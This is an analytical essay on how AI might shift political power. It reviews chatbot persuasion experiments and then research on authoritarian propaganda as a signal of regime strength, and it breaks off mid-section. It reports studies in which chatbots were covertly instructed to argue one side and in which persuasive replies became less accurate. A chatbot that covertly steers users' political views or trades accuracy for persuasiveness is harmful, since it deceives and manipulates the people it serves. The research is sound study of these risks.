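# How AI could shift political power without changing what people believe

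## The usual model of AI influence, and what it leaves out

AI influence on politics is the use of artificial intelligence to affect who holds power and what they can do with it. Most attention goes to large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own, and to the chatbots that run on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These systems can discuss almost any political question fluently, and one operator can run thousands of copies at once, so governments, AI companies and academics have asked how they might affect public opinion.

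People usually treat AI's political influence as a question about persuasion, meaning influence that works by changing a person's attitudes or beliefs about the merits of something. An attitude is how far a person favours a policy, leader or cause. Researchers can measure a change in attitude quite cheaply by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement before and after they talk to a chatbot.

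Political power also depends on things that this kind of test does not measure. A government that most citizens dislike can last for decades if each expects the others to stay at home rather than protest. A party with fewer sympathisers can beat a larger one whose supporters do not vote. Propaganda researchers have described messages that affect such behaviour by showing strength, changing what people expect of one another, giving members of a group a way to display loyalty, or mobilising supporters and discouraging opponents from taking part. Whether AI makes these methods cheaper or more effective is a separate question from whether it changes minds. Persuasion research is still the place to start, because it is the best developed part of the field and its measurements are precise enough to make their limits clear.

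### From changed minds to power

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what would have to be true for it to succeed. In the usual threat model for AI influence, AI causes harm by changing what people believe. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early account of this model, defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. The definition includes changes that nobody intended, such as when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced in 2022 that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient.

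In the usual model, people first spend time with a chatbot and come to trust it. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot popular in China, averaged 23 conversational turns a session in an in-house study, compared with nine in text chats between humans. Whoever controls the chatbot then uses that trust to influence people. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks what the user thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. An attack advertisement cannot adapt to each viewer in this way, and canvassers, who can, are expensive or hard to recruit. An operator using software could try to persuade millions of people directly, without waiting for opinions to spread from person to person, so a population's views could shift before its institutions had time to respond. Persuasive power would move towards actors with AI expertise, money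 and personal data, and towards those least restrained by regulation.

Another worry is that AI could influence beliefs gradually. If people spend years using AI assistants, tutors and companions that reflect the owner's ideology, each new generation may adopt that ideology almost unchanged, and an authoritarian government would have less to fear from people changing their minds.

For any of this to succeed, AI has to move attitudes by a useful amount, and people have to give it their attention without being paid to. The change must last until it matters and withstand what the other side says. People must also act on their new attitudes. Burtell and Woodside discuss this last condition briefly. Following the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, they distinguish opinions (the answers people give to specific questions) from attitudes (inclinations to approach or avoid something). They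 think the worst dangers often come from attitudes, because attitudes "more closely reflect the real actions that people take". That seems a fair assumption for a purchase or a secret ballot, but it is much weaker for a strike or an uprising, where what people do depends on more than what they want.

### How far AI moves attitudes

The evidence for the first condition is now strong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no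 persuasive conversation.

Conversation shifted people's views 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person, which much commentary had feared, added less than half a percentage point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 percentage points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Across the prompts, a model that made more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 percentage points per extra claim.

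Replies that made more claims were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They also made a small open model, which anyone can download, as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. To do this, they trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade best, and had it choose the reply at every turn.

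These experiments could not show how AI compares with people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the three experiments on attitudes, each participant rated one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

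The team tried to give the humans a good chance against the AI. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary participants and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The top prize was £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

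| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Attitude shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight further hours, with the coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
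| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, whichever group of humans it was compared with. Among people who began by opposing the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average.

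The most informative result came when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Under the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the rate at which it supplies material, and there is no sign here of a rhetorical technique that humans lack. A draw with champion debaters is still remarkable for a system that an operator can copy at will, and no operator has a reason to impose these limits.

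A fourth experiment measured donations instead of attitudes. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is small-scale evidence that AI can change what people do as well as how they fill in questionnaires. It does not settle how attitudes and actions relate in general. The same team points out that earlier experiments with petitions and donations had found that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated.

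### Attention, decay and counter-messages

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to talk and were paid for it. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon gives this as a main reason to doubt that AI will swing elections, because outside a study, a message has to reach people who have little attention to spare and who discount sources they dislike. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for this in a cost estimate, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller's observation that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Once people were exposed to them, the chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting an audience, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot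 and $100 by ordinary campaigning, but they judged the ordinary methods much easier to scale.

The acceptance half of that estimate is already out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up by Chen, Kalla and a co-author, tested seven newer models and found that they now persuade people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements. The reception half has held up better, and the best evidence for it is very recent.

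Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the scenario many people fear most, in which a company quietly instructs its chatbot to take sides. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

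Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot measure, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote. Much of the difference arose because many users in the stealth group never saw the message. After five weeks only a third had seen it, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it. The message also did little to persuade those who did see it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw its case more than twice as often, but their attitudes moved no further, perhaps because a passing remark of about fifty words is less persuasive than a full argument. Some users also noticed the persuasion,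 and the stealth group rated the service as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

This seriously weakens the idea that AI assistants could nudge a nation into line, at least where the company relies on instructions to an otherwise ordinary chatbot and users can switch to another. It is less relevant to a campaign that texts voters to start a conversation and is open about what it wants. The right comparison for that campaign is the open conversation, and we don't know how many voters would reply.

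The next difficulty is that the effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers recontacted 2,782 participants from the contest with experts, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no remaining effect on a new donation decision. Fading matters less to a campaign, which can hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, than to an attempt to change a population's ideology slowly. That would need either lasting effects or endless repetition, and nobody has yet shown that the effects of repetition accumulate. Velez and colleagues saw no growth over their eight weeks, though at a very low dose.

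Opposing persuasion may also limit a model's influence. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that anyone a model persuades in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election, and that whatever led the person to the old belief will still be there afterwards. The argument is sensible, but the contest he describes has no good test yet. Researchers have tested warnings instead. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly told some participants that language models can be set up to persuade and may select the information they present. Across 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in belief by about half. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that attacks on a chatbot's political neutrality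 also weakened its effect on economic misconceptions that people already held.

The warnings seem to work by making people suspicious of the motive behind a message. Just knowing that a chatbot is a machine makes little difference. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as a human and another as an AI, and the two were equally persuasive. Even a warning that halves the effect leaves some persuasion, so AI is very good at persuading people who will sit and listen, but its effects in ordinary life will usually be a fraction of those in the laboratory.

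### When attitudes do not decide the matter

These doubts all concern how far attitudes move, but for some political acts, attitudes aren't the obstacle. A worker who hates the management may be wondering whether to join an illegal strike, or an officer who despises the president may have heard that other units may refuse orders. Each already has a motive to act, but needs to know whether the strike or refusal will succeed and what will happen to those who joined if it fails.

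A simple decision rule makes the point exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it from data. A person joins a risky collective act if

p·g + s > c + (1 − p)·k

Here g is how much the person values success, and p is the person's estimate of the chance of success, which depends on the opponent's strength and on how many others join. The social reward of taking part, such as the respect of friends or the pleasure of standing with one's own side, is s. The effort is c, and the punishment if the attempt fails is k. The left side is the person's expected gain, and the right side is the expected loss. Success brings g with probability p, and failure brings k with probability 1 − p. The effort and the social reward are the same whether or not the attempt succeeds.

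Persuasion changes g. Someone who wants to stop a protest by persuasion must make the protesters care less about its cause. The other kinds of influence change the other variables. A parade of armoured vehicles lowers p, and so does a rumour that nobody else is coming. Directions to the meeting point and a lift there lower c. A group that honours those who turn up raises s. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher Dan Williams describes a similar effect, in which people who give their time to spreading a group's beliefs often earn status and trust within it, and so have a reason to spread those beliefs that does not depend on their content.

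Suppose that g = 10, k = 10, c = 1 and s = 0. If the person puts the chance of success at 0.6, the left side is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the right side is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, so the person joins. If the estimate then falls to 0.5, the left side falls to 5, the right side rises to 6, and the person stays at home. Because g has not changed, a pollster would record the same support for the cause both times, and a researcher testing for persuasion would find no effect.

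An opponent would have to push g below 8.33 to get the same result by persuasion with p still at 0.6, because 0.6 × 8.33 is 5. The other terms also have break-even points.

| Term | Value at the start | The person stays at home if it |
|---|---|---|
| g, value of success | 10 | falls below 8.33 |
| p, chance of success | 0.6 | falls below 0.55 |
| c, effort | 1 | rises above 2 |
| k, punishment for failure | 10 | rises above 12.5 |
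| s, social reward | 0 | falls below −1 (friends disapprove) |

Suppose, for illustration, that g, how much somebody values a cause, is proportional to an attitude score out of 100. Cutting g by one sixth would then mean lowering a committed supporter's score from 80 to about 67. That 13-point drop is almost exactly what the best AI persuaders achieved by the end of a conversation, and seven times the effect that remained months later. The move from 0.6 to 0.55 only requires the supporter to become somewhat more pessimistic about the odds, without valuing the cause any less.

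The algebra also shows when each method has the most effect. When p falls by 0.1, the balance in favour of joining drops by 0.1 × (g + k), which is 2 in the example, because the person loses some of the hoped-for gain and takes on more of the expected punishment. An opponent would have to cut g by a third to get the same drop through g alone. If the punishment doubles, the same fall in p lowers the balance by 3, while a given change in g has the same effect as before. Under this rule, then, expectations matter more the harsher the regime. When failure brings no punishment, k drops out. Giving away part of a £1 bonus in private carries no risk of punishment, and casting a secret ballot carries almost none. The persuasion experiments have mostly studied acts like these, where attitudes have the best chance of deciding what people do.

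The rule leaves out a lot, including people who act from anger or duty without working out the odds. It also faces a free-rider problem. If a revolution succeeds, people who stayed home benefit from the new government too, so a strictly selfish person would count only the difference their own participation makes. The rule avoids this by treating g as the value of having taken part in a success. Readers who find that too generous can make g smaller, and p will still affect the decision separately.

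### Beliefs about the cause and beliefs about other people

One might object that all of this is still persuasion. A person's estimate of the chance of success is more or less a belief, so a parade that lowers p changes a belief, and so does a rumour about turnout. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any alteration of users' beliefs by AI systems, so a chatbot that spread the rumour would be persuading its users.

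The objection is right that these are all beliefs, but the distinction still holds because they are about different things. Some are about merits, such as whether a policy is good or a leader is honest. Others are about how strong the opponent is. Still others are second-order beliefs, which are about what other people believe or will do. Suppose two neighbours hate the same governor equally, but only one goes to Saturday's protest, because she expects the square to be full and the other expects it to be empty. An argument about the governor's record would not change what either of them does, since both already hate the governor.

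Burtell and Woodside come close to this when they discuss astroturfing, the manufacture of fake grassroots support. They note that people already misjudge how common various views are, and that automation would let a government deploy large numbers of impersonators far more cheaply. They see this as harmful because people conform to the views around them, so a false impression of popularity "can alter one's own views". No doubt it sometimes does, and to that extent the two kinds of belief are not independent, since a fall in p may later lower g. But a false impression can also do harm without changing anyone's own views, as in the worked example, where the person stayed at home even though their convictions had not changed.

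The usual tests would miss this, even when the message is about other people. According to Stafford, one of the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments was to show people that others already agreed with the position. The researchers scored it, like the rest, by how far participants' own agreement moved. Someone who finished that conversation with the same opinion, but newly certain that most of the country shared it, would have counted as unpersuaded. To detect the change, the researchers would have had to ask participants how many other people they thought agreed, and how many of them would act on it.

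## Propaganda as a show of strength

Several political scientists argue that propaganda can work like a parade of armoured vehicles, making protest look hopeless without improving anyone's opinion of the government. They argue that it can do this even when its audience finds it ridiculous.

### Acting "as if" in Syria

The best-known case is Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled for thirty years. His picture was everywhere, and official speakers praised him as a father, a "gallant knight" and the country's "premier pharmacist". According to *Ambiguities of Domination*, Wedeen's study of this cult of personality, most Syrians did not believe such claims, and neither did the people who composed them. The government still kept spending scarce money on them.

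Lisa Wedeen, a political scientist, spent two and a half years in Syria between 1985 and 1996 and interviewed more than 100 people, from senior officials to dissidents. In *Acting "As If"* (1998), she retells a story about a soldier, M, that she heard from a close friend of his. A visiting officer ordered a regiment's soldiers to describe their dreams from the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed a ladder of fire to kiss it. Another said he had watched the leader crush the sun in his hands and then light up the dark earth with his own face. When M's turn came, he told the officer he had dreamed that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom, and he was beaten and discharged.

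Nobody present can have thought that the dreams were real. The officer learned that nearly all the soldiers would say something absurd on demand, and each soldier learned the same about the others. The officer learned nothing about what they believed. Wedeen argues that the regime gained power this way, by making citizens act "as if" they revered the leader, and that it cared much less whether they did. The absurdity helped, since people may repeat a plausible claim because they agree with it, but hardly anyone calls a president the nation's leading pharmacist unless they have to. A reviewer in Middle East Quarterly quotes Wedeen as writing that the regime could make people "say the ridiculous". The cult also gave people something to subvert, as M's answer showed.

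### From monuments to television news

Syrians had to take part in the cult, but a ruler may get a similar effect from a message that nobody looks at closely. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a post on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, discusses an argument that the French historian Paul Veyne made about Trajan's Column in Rome. A frieze of 184 scenes and about a thousand figures winds up the thirty-metre column and depicts the emperor's conquest of Dacia. A visitor on the ground can make out only the first two turns, so the column fails to inform Romans about the war. Veyne thought that its excess expressed Trajan's greatness anyway. He compared it to loudspeakers in the streets of an authoritarian state, which matter more for being everywhere than for what they broadcast.

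The blog post calls this costly signalling. A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because those who lack the quality would find the act too difficult. In 2015 the political scientist Haifeng Huang built a theory of modern propaganda on the same idea, in an article with the same title as the post. He distinguishes between hard and soft propaganda. Hard propaganda, such as wooden slogans, is crude and heavy-handed, and few people find it convincing. Soft propaganda, such as a credible-looking news report or an engaging film, is subtler and meant to convince. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) concedes that the line between them depends on the context and the audience.

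Huang's standard example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, China's flagship television news programme. Many Chinese viewers dislike and mock it, but it still airs nationwide at seven every evening, and a government that can arrange this must have a great deal of money and organisation. Even viewers who find every item laughable can infer that the government has these resources, which bears directly on whether a protest would be worth the risk. Viewers may also assume that the programme has persuaded or intimidated their neighbours, an effect called presumed influence, but the signalling theory does not depend on this.

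Huang first looked for the effect among students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. Only 8.0 per cent said they studied even somewhat actively for the courses, and the rest half-listened, crammed before the exams or skipped classes. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government than those who remembered less, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argued that the courses had taught students that the government was strong, but not that it was good.

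The blog's author suspected instead that abler students may simply judge the government's strength more accurately. A commenter signing as "HF", apparently Huang, replied that the analysis compared students of similar academic standing, whose attention to these courses had varied for more or less random reasons. This answers part of the objection. But a cautious student might both pay attention in political lectures and stay away from protests, and comparing students with similar marks would not account for differences in caution.

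### A model with two kinds of regime

The theory depends on propaganda costing a weak regime more than a strong one, as a small model shows. Suppose that a country has either a strong regime, which could probably put down a protest, or a weak one, which probably could not. The regime knows which it is, but the citizens do not. It chooses a volume of propaganda, *m*, such as hours of compulsory broadcasting a week. Each unit costs *a* for a strong regime and *b* for a weak one. *b* is larger than *a* because a strong regime already has obedient editors and local officials, whereas a weak one has to bribe or threaten people to get the same hours on air. If the citizens conclude that the regime is strong, it gains *D*, the value of avoiding protests. The content of the broadcasts plays no part in the model.

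Suppose the citizens take any volume of at least m as proof of strength, and anything less as proof of weakness. A regime that reaches m gains D and pays for the broadcasts. A regime that falls short gains nothing, so it may as well spend nothing. The strong regime is willing to reach m if D − am is at least zero, which means that m is no more than D/a. The weak regime is unwilling to copy it if D − bm is zero or less, which means that m is at least D/b. The signal therefore separates the two when

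D/b ≤ m ≤ D/a

If D = 12, a = 1 and b = 3, this range runs from 4 to 12.

| Volume the citizens require (m) | Strong regime's net gain (12 − m) | Weak regime's net gain (12 − 3m) | Who broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | Both |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | Only the strong regime |
| 8 | 4 | −12 | Only the strong regime |
| 12 | 0 | −24 | Only the strong regime |
| 13 | −1 | −27 | Neither |

At 4, the weak regime would break even by copying, and at 12, the strong regime breaks even by broadcasting. The table assumes that the weak regime holds back in the first case and the strong regime goes ahead in the second.

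The signal can affect whether a citizen protests by changing their estimate of the chance of success. Under the decision rule from the previous section, a citizen with g = 10, k = 10, c = 1 and s = 0 joins a protest if that chance is above 0.55. Suppose that a protest succeeds 80 per cent of the time against a weak regime and 40 per cent of the time against a strong one, and that the citizen at first thinks the two equally likely. The overall chance is then 0.6, and the citizen joins. If only a strong regime would broadcast at volume 4, a citizen who sees that volume lowers the estimate to 0.4 and stays at home. If citizens required only volume 3, both kinds of regime would broadcast at that volume, so citizens could not use it to tell them apart. The estimate would stay at 0.6, and the propaganda would deter nobody.

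The ratio of the top of the range to the bottom is b/a, which is 3 here, so the range narrows as the weak regime's costs fall towards the strong regime's. Anything that makes it cheaper for weak regimes to produce propaganda in volume, as AI may, therefore threatens the signal.

The model also assumes that looking strong is worth the same amount, D, to both regimes, which is probably wrong. Looking weak is more dangerous for a weak regime, which may fall to the protest that follows, than for a strong one, which can crush it. Suppose that looking strong is worth 24 to the weak regime and still 12 to the strong one. The weak regime will now copy any volume below 24/3 = 8, so the range that signals strength shrinks to between 8 and 12. If looking strong is worth more than 36 to the weak regime, it will copy any volume that the strong one would pay for, and volume will no longer signal strength.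 Propaganda is therefore least informative about regimes that are fighting for survival. The signal also requires citizens to treat volume as informative. If they ignored it, neither regime would have a reason to pay for it.

### What happened when Huang tested it

Huang tested the theory in April 2016, during a propaganda campaign that many educated Chinese people found old-fashioned. He recruited 598 participants through a Chinese crowdsourcing website and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first read an extravagant poem in praise of Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency Xinhua, next to a photograph of a television slogan pledging absolute loyalty to the Party. The second read a state media editorial that used language recalling the Cultural Revolution to attack Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi. The third read a report that 95 per cent of overseas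 viewers were satisfied with the state broadcaster's New Year gala, which people in China had widely mocked. The fourth read no propaganda.

All the participants then answered five questions about matters such as the government's responsiveness and their own interest in moving abroad. Huang added the answers into one index of opinion. He also asked how willing they were to join a "collective walk", a phrase Chinese internet users understand to mean a protest.

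| Message | Change in opinion (sum of five items) | Change in willingness to protest (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem and photograph | −0.313 (p < 0.01) | −0.067 (p < 0.10) |
| Attack on Ren Zhiqiang | −0.203 (p < 0.05) | −0.084 (p < 0.05) |
| Gala report | −0.053 (not significant) | −0.059 (p < 0.10) |
| All three together | −0.188 (p < 0.05) | −0.069 (p < 0.05) |

Participants who read propaganda thought worse of the regime and were also less willing to protest against it. Persuasion alone cannot explain this, since people who like a government less should be more willing to oppose it. None of the subgroups Huang examined became more favourable to the regime, including people who started out sympathetic.

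The statistical evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. Each group had only about 150 people. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time (p < 0.05). By that standard, only one of the three messages significantly reduced willingness to protest, while the other two met only the looser 10 per cent threshold. When Huang combined the groups, the fall was significant, but its plausible range runs from about 0.01 to 0.12, so the true effect might be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. When the five opinion items were tested separately in the combined groups, only interest in moving abroad changed significantly.

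Participants may also have become more guarded after reading state propaganda and hidden their willingness to protest. If so, they should also have hidden their low opinion of the government, but they did the opposite. However, a question about protest is riskier to answer honestly than one about moving abroad. A problem that is harder to resolve is that Huang did not report how strong participants thought the government was, so the experiment shows the pattern that the signalling theory predicts without measuring the belief that is supposed to cause it.

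The experiment also left the model's main prediction untested. In the model, people infer a government's strength from the volume and cost of its propaganda, but each participant read only one message, in a survey the researcher had paid for. Huang reasonably treats the message as a reminder of what the state can impose on everyone, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder. It could not show whether twice as much propaganda makes a government look stronger, or whether people would discount propaganda they knew was cheap.

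### Why not use soft propaganda?

A regime that wanted obedience without resentment might do better with subtler propaganda. Soft propaganda sometimes persuades. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made realistic imitations of Chinese state news and found that viewers moved towards the policies in the videos, with effects up to 48 hours later. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, found that nationalist videos increased anti-foreign feeling for at least five to seven days and made viewers more willing to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. But both teams showed participants the videos, and outside an experiment people choose what to watch. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, point out that little is known about whether a softer style attracts a larger audience.

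Huang suggests two reasons why governments keep using hard propaganda. They may need to look strong quickly, and he notes that China turned to cruder propaganda as economic growth slowed. Junior officials may also find slogans easier to write than good television. This second reason has nothing to do with signalling, so a dull slogan is not necessarily part of a strategy. *A Theory of Autocratic Propaganda* (Carter and Carter, 2023) includes both kinds of propaganda in one formal model. In the model, citizens are unsure how well the regime performs and how much repression it can carry out, and the ruler uses propaganda to shape both beliefs. Which belief matters more depends partly on how far elections constrain the ruler.

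### Venezuela and Türkiye

*A difficult test for hard propaganda* (Lutscher and Donnay, 2025) studied propaganda in Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro in 2020, when the country was in crisis. This was a much harder case than China in 2016, where citizens had little reason to doubt the government's strength. In an online survey, Venezuelans rated propaganda images as stronger than more neutral political communication. They did so regardless of how strong they already thought the government was, which the researchers had not expected. After seeing the propaganda, respondents were less willing to join anti-government protests but reported more motivation to challenge the regime. Motivation and willingness to protest had also moved in opposite directions in China.

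The Venezuelan result fits the general idea of the signalling theory better than it fits the formal model. Images that highlighted the army's support deterred people most, and a photograph of a president with his generals costs very little to publish. It probably deters people because a ruler whose generals had deserted him could not easily stage it. If so, keeping the generals loyal is the expensive part, and the model's m and b describe only part of what viewers respond to.

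*The effects of government propaganda in electoral authoritarian regimes* (Lutscher, Dræge and Knutsen, 2026) then reported two experiments in Türkiye, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government dominates the media but has to win contested elections. The first experiment had 2,312 respondents and ran in November and December 2022, when little was happening politically. The second had 3,974 and ran in April and May 2023, in the middle of a fierce election campaign. Some respondents watched a three-minute government video about the strength and unity of the nation, from Gallipoli to the failed coup of 2016, while the control group watched a slideshow of nature scenes. The second experiment also used another government video, a march about Turkish military history.

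In Türkiye in 2022, the video reduced opponents' willingness to join anti-government protests by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 in Huang's experiment and 0.13 in Venezuela. In *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues also report the results on a simpler scale, where willingness fell by six to seven percentage points in Venezuela and in Türkiye in 2022. During the 2023 campaign, neither video significantly reduced opponents' willingness to protest, though both still made them angrier and more anxious.

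The videos raised opponents' anger by about half a standard deviation in every comparison, and Lutscher and colleagues estimate that this anger by itself made opponents slightly more willing to protest. The videos also raised anxiety, but the team could not show consistently that anxiety kept people at home. An unemotional judgement that protest would fail might explain the deterrence in 2022, but this is a guess. The method for separating these causes also relies on strong assumptions.

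The videos also affected people who already backed Erdoğan. Their sense of belonging to society rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, and in 2022 they became more willing to post in support of the government. In the main analysis, they were not significantly more willing to join pro-government protests. When the researchers instead defined supporters by the party they voted for, the march made them more willing both to post and to protest during the 2023 campaign, by just under 0.2 standard deviations each. So a broadcast that no longer frightens opponents may still help a ruler who needs his supporters in the streets. Opponents also reported a somewhat stronger sense of belonging, perhaps because many of them are patriots too.

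Many opponents who saw a government video thought that the government was running the survey, which could undermine the Turkish findings. The share was 50 per cent in 2022 and 61 per cent in 2023, compared with 16 and 19 per cent in the control groups. People who suspect that the state is reading their answers may well say that they would never protest. The researchers also asked an indirect question that lets people hide their individual answers, and found no sign that respondents were concealing a willingness to protest. But they asked it only in 2023, when there was no deterrent effect to explain. The timing of the effect is better evidence that caution doesn't explain it. If caution had caused the drop in 2022, there should also have been a drop in 2023, when more respondents were suspicious.

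### The American backlash

In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, the Trump administration published pictures of a kind that scholars associate with authoritarian governments. Within two weeks, Lutscher and Donnay, in *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?*, surveyed 1,019 American adults. One picture showed President Trump walking in front of the White House with his inner circle, including the country's highest-ranking general, and another showed him addressing security forces. A conventional portrait of him at his desk in the Oval Office was the baseline. Respondents saw two of the three pictures side by side, chose the one that looked stronger, and rated how willing they would be to join an anti-government protest after seeing each.

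Trump's opponents rated the picture with the security forces as stronger than the portrait, but they were more willing to protest after seeing it, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The picture with the inner circle raised their willingness by 0.08, about as much as hard propaganda had lowered willingness to protest in Huang's experiment. Opponents also found the inner-circle picture less appropriate than the portrait. Trump's supporters rated both pictures as stronger than the portrait and neither as less appropriate.

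These figures may overstate the contrast between the two pictures, because showing them side by side encourages people to exaggerate it. Most respondents also followed the news closely and had probably already seen these pictures or similar ones. Still, the American result shows that a message can make a government look stronger without making its opponents more obedient.

### Warnings and reversals

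Trinh and Truong (2025), in *A Warning from Above*, come closest to testing why propaganda deters. Authoritarian governments often respond to protests with stories about troublemakers and foreign agents. These stories might work by persuasion, making the protesters look bad, or as a warning that the government intends to punish people and is able to. Trinh and Truong showed such propaganda to respondents in a survey of 950 people in Vietnam and used a statistical method to separate the two effects. The propaganda seems to have weakened support for protests more by changing beliefs about the government's intentions and capacity than by making the protesters look illegitimate. In the terms of the decision rule, it mostly affected p and k. The study measured support for protests, which is not the same as willingness to join one.

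A signal of strength still has content, and that content can weaken the signal. For nearly three years, Chinese state media praised the "Zero-COVID" policy of strict lockdowns. Protests spread in November 2022, the government dropped almost all the restrictions in early December, and the same media began to promote reopening. *Twisted tongue* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) reports an experiment conducted that month with 3,314 respondents. Four groups read real extracts from Xinhua, and a control group read a report about an astronomical event. Two of the four groups read only a message in favour of reopening, one in hard language and one in soft. The other two first read a November message defending Zero-COVID, in the same style. All respondents then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to protest against a hypothetical seven-day lockdown where they lived.

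The hard message about reopening had no clear deterrent effect when people read it on its own. Willingness to protest fell by 0.088 points, which chance could easily produce. Respondents did become more likely, by 0.241 points, to think that the state would regard such a protest as rightful. This makes sense because the protest in the scenario was against local officials, and the central government had just forcefully announced that it wanted restrictions lifted, which gave people an excuse to defy those officials.

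People who read both hard messages, first demanding lockdowns and then demanding reopening, became 0.230 points less willing to protest. Yang and Zhu suggest that a regime looks more dominant when it can reverse itself overnight and sound just as certain each time. This would fit Wedeen's account of Syria, where the regime's power lay in making people go along with absurd claims. But this group had also read twice as much hard propaganda, including a speech by Xi, so the amount or the speaker might explain the result just as well. A rough calculation from the published p-values also suggests that the gap between the two hard-propaganda groups could be due to chance.

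Contradiction did harm the soft messages. People who read experts defending lockdowns and then experts defending reopening rated the government's handling of the pandemic 0.163 points lower, though neither soft version had a measurable effect on willingness to protest. Inconsistency does more harm to a message that has to be believed than to one that only has to look powerful.

### When the signal deters and when it provokes

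The countries differ most clearly in what protesters could expect to suffer. The decision rule shows why this could reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hard propaganda lowers a person's estimate of success from 0.6 to 0.4, but also causes enough outrage to raise s, the satisfaction of protesting in itself, from 0 to 2.5.

| Punishment if the protest fails (k) | Balance in favour of joining before the propaganda | Balance after it |
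|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 |

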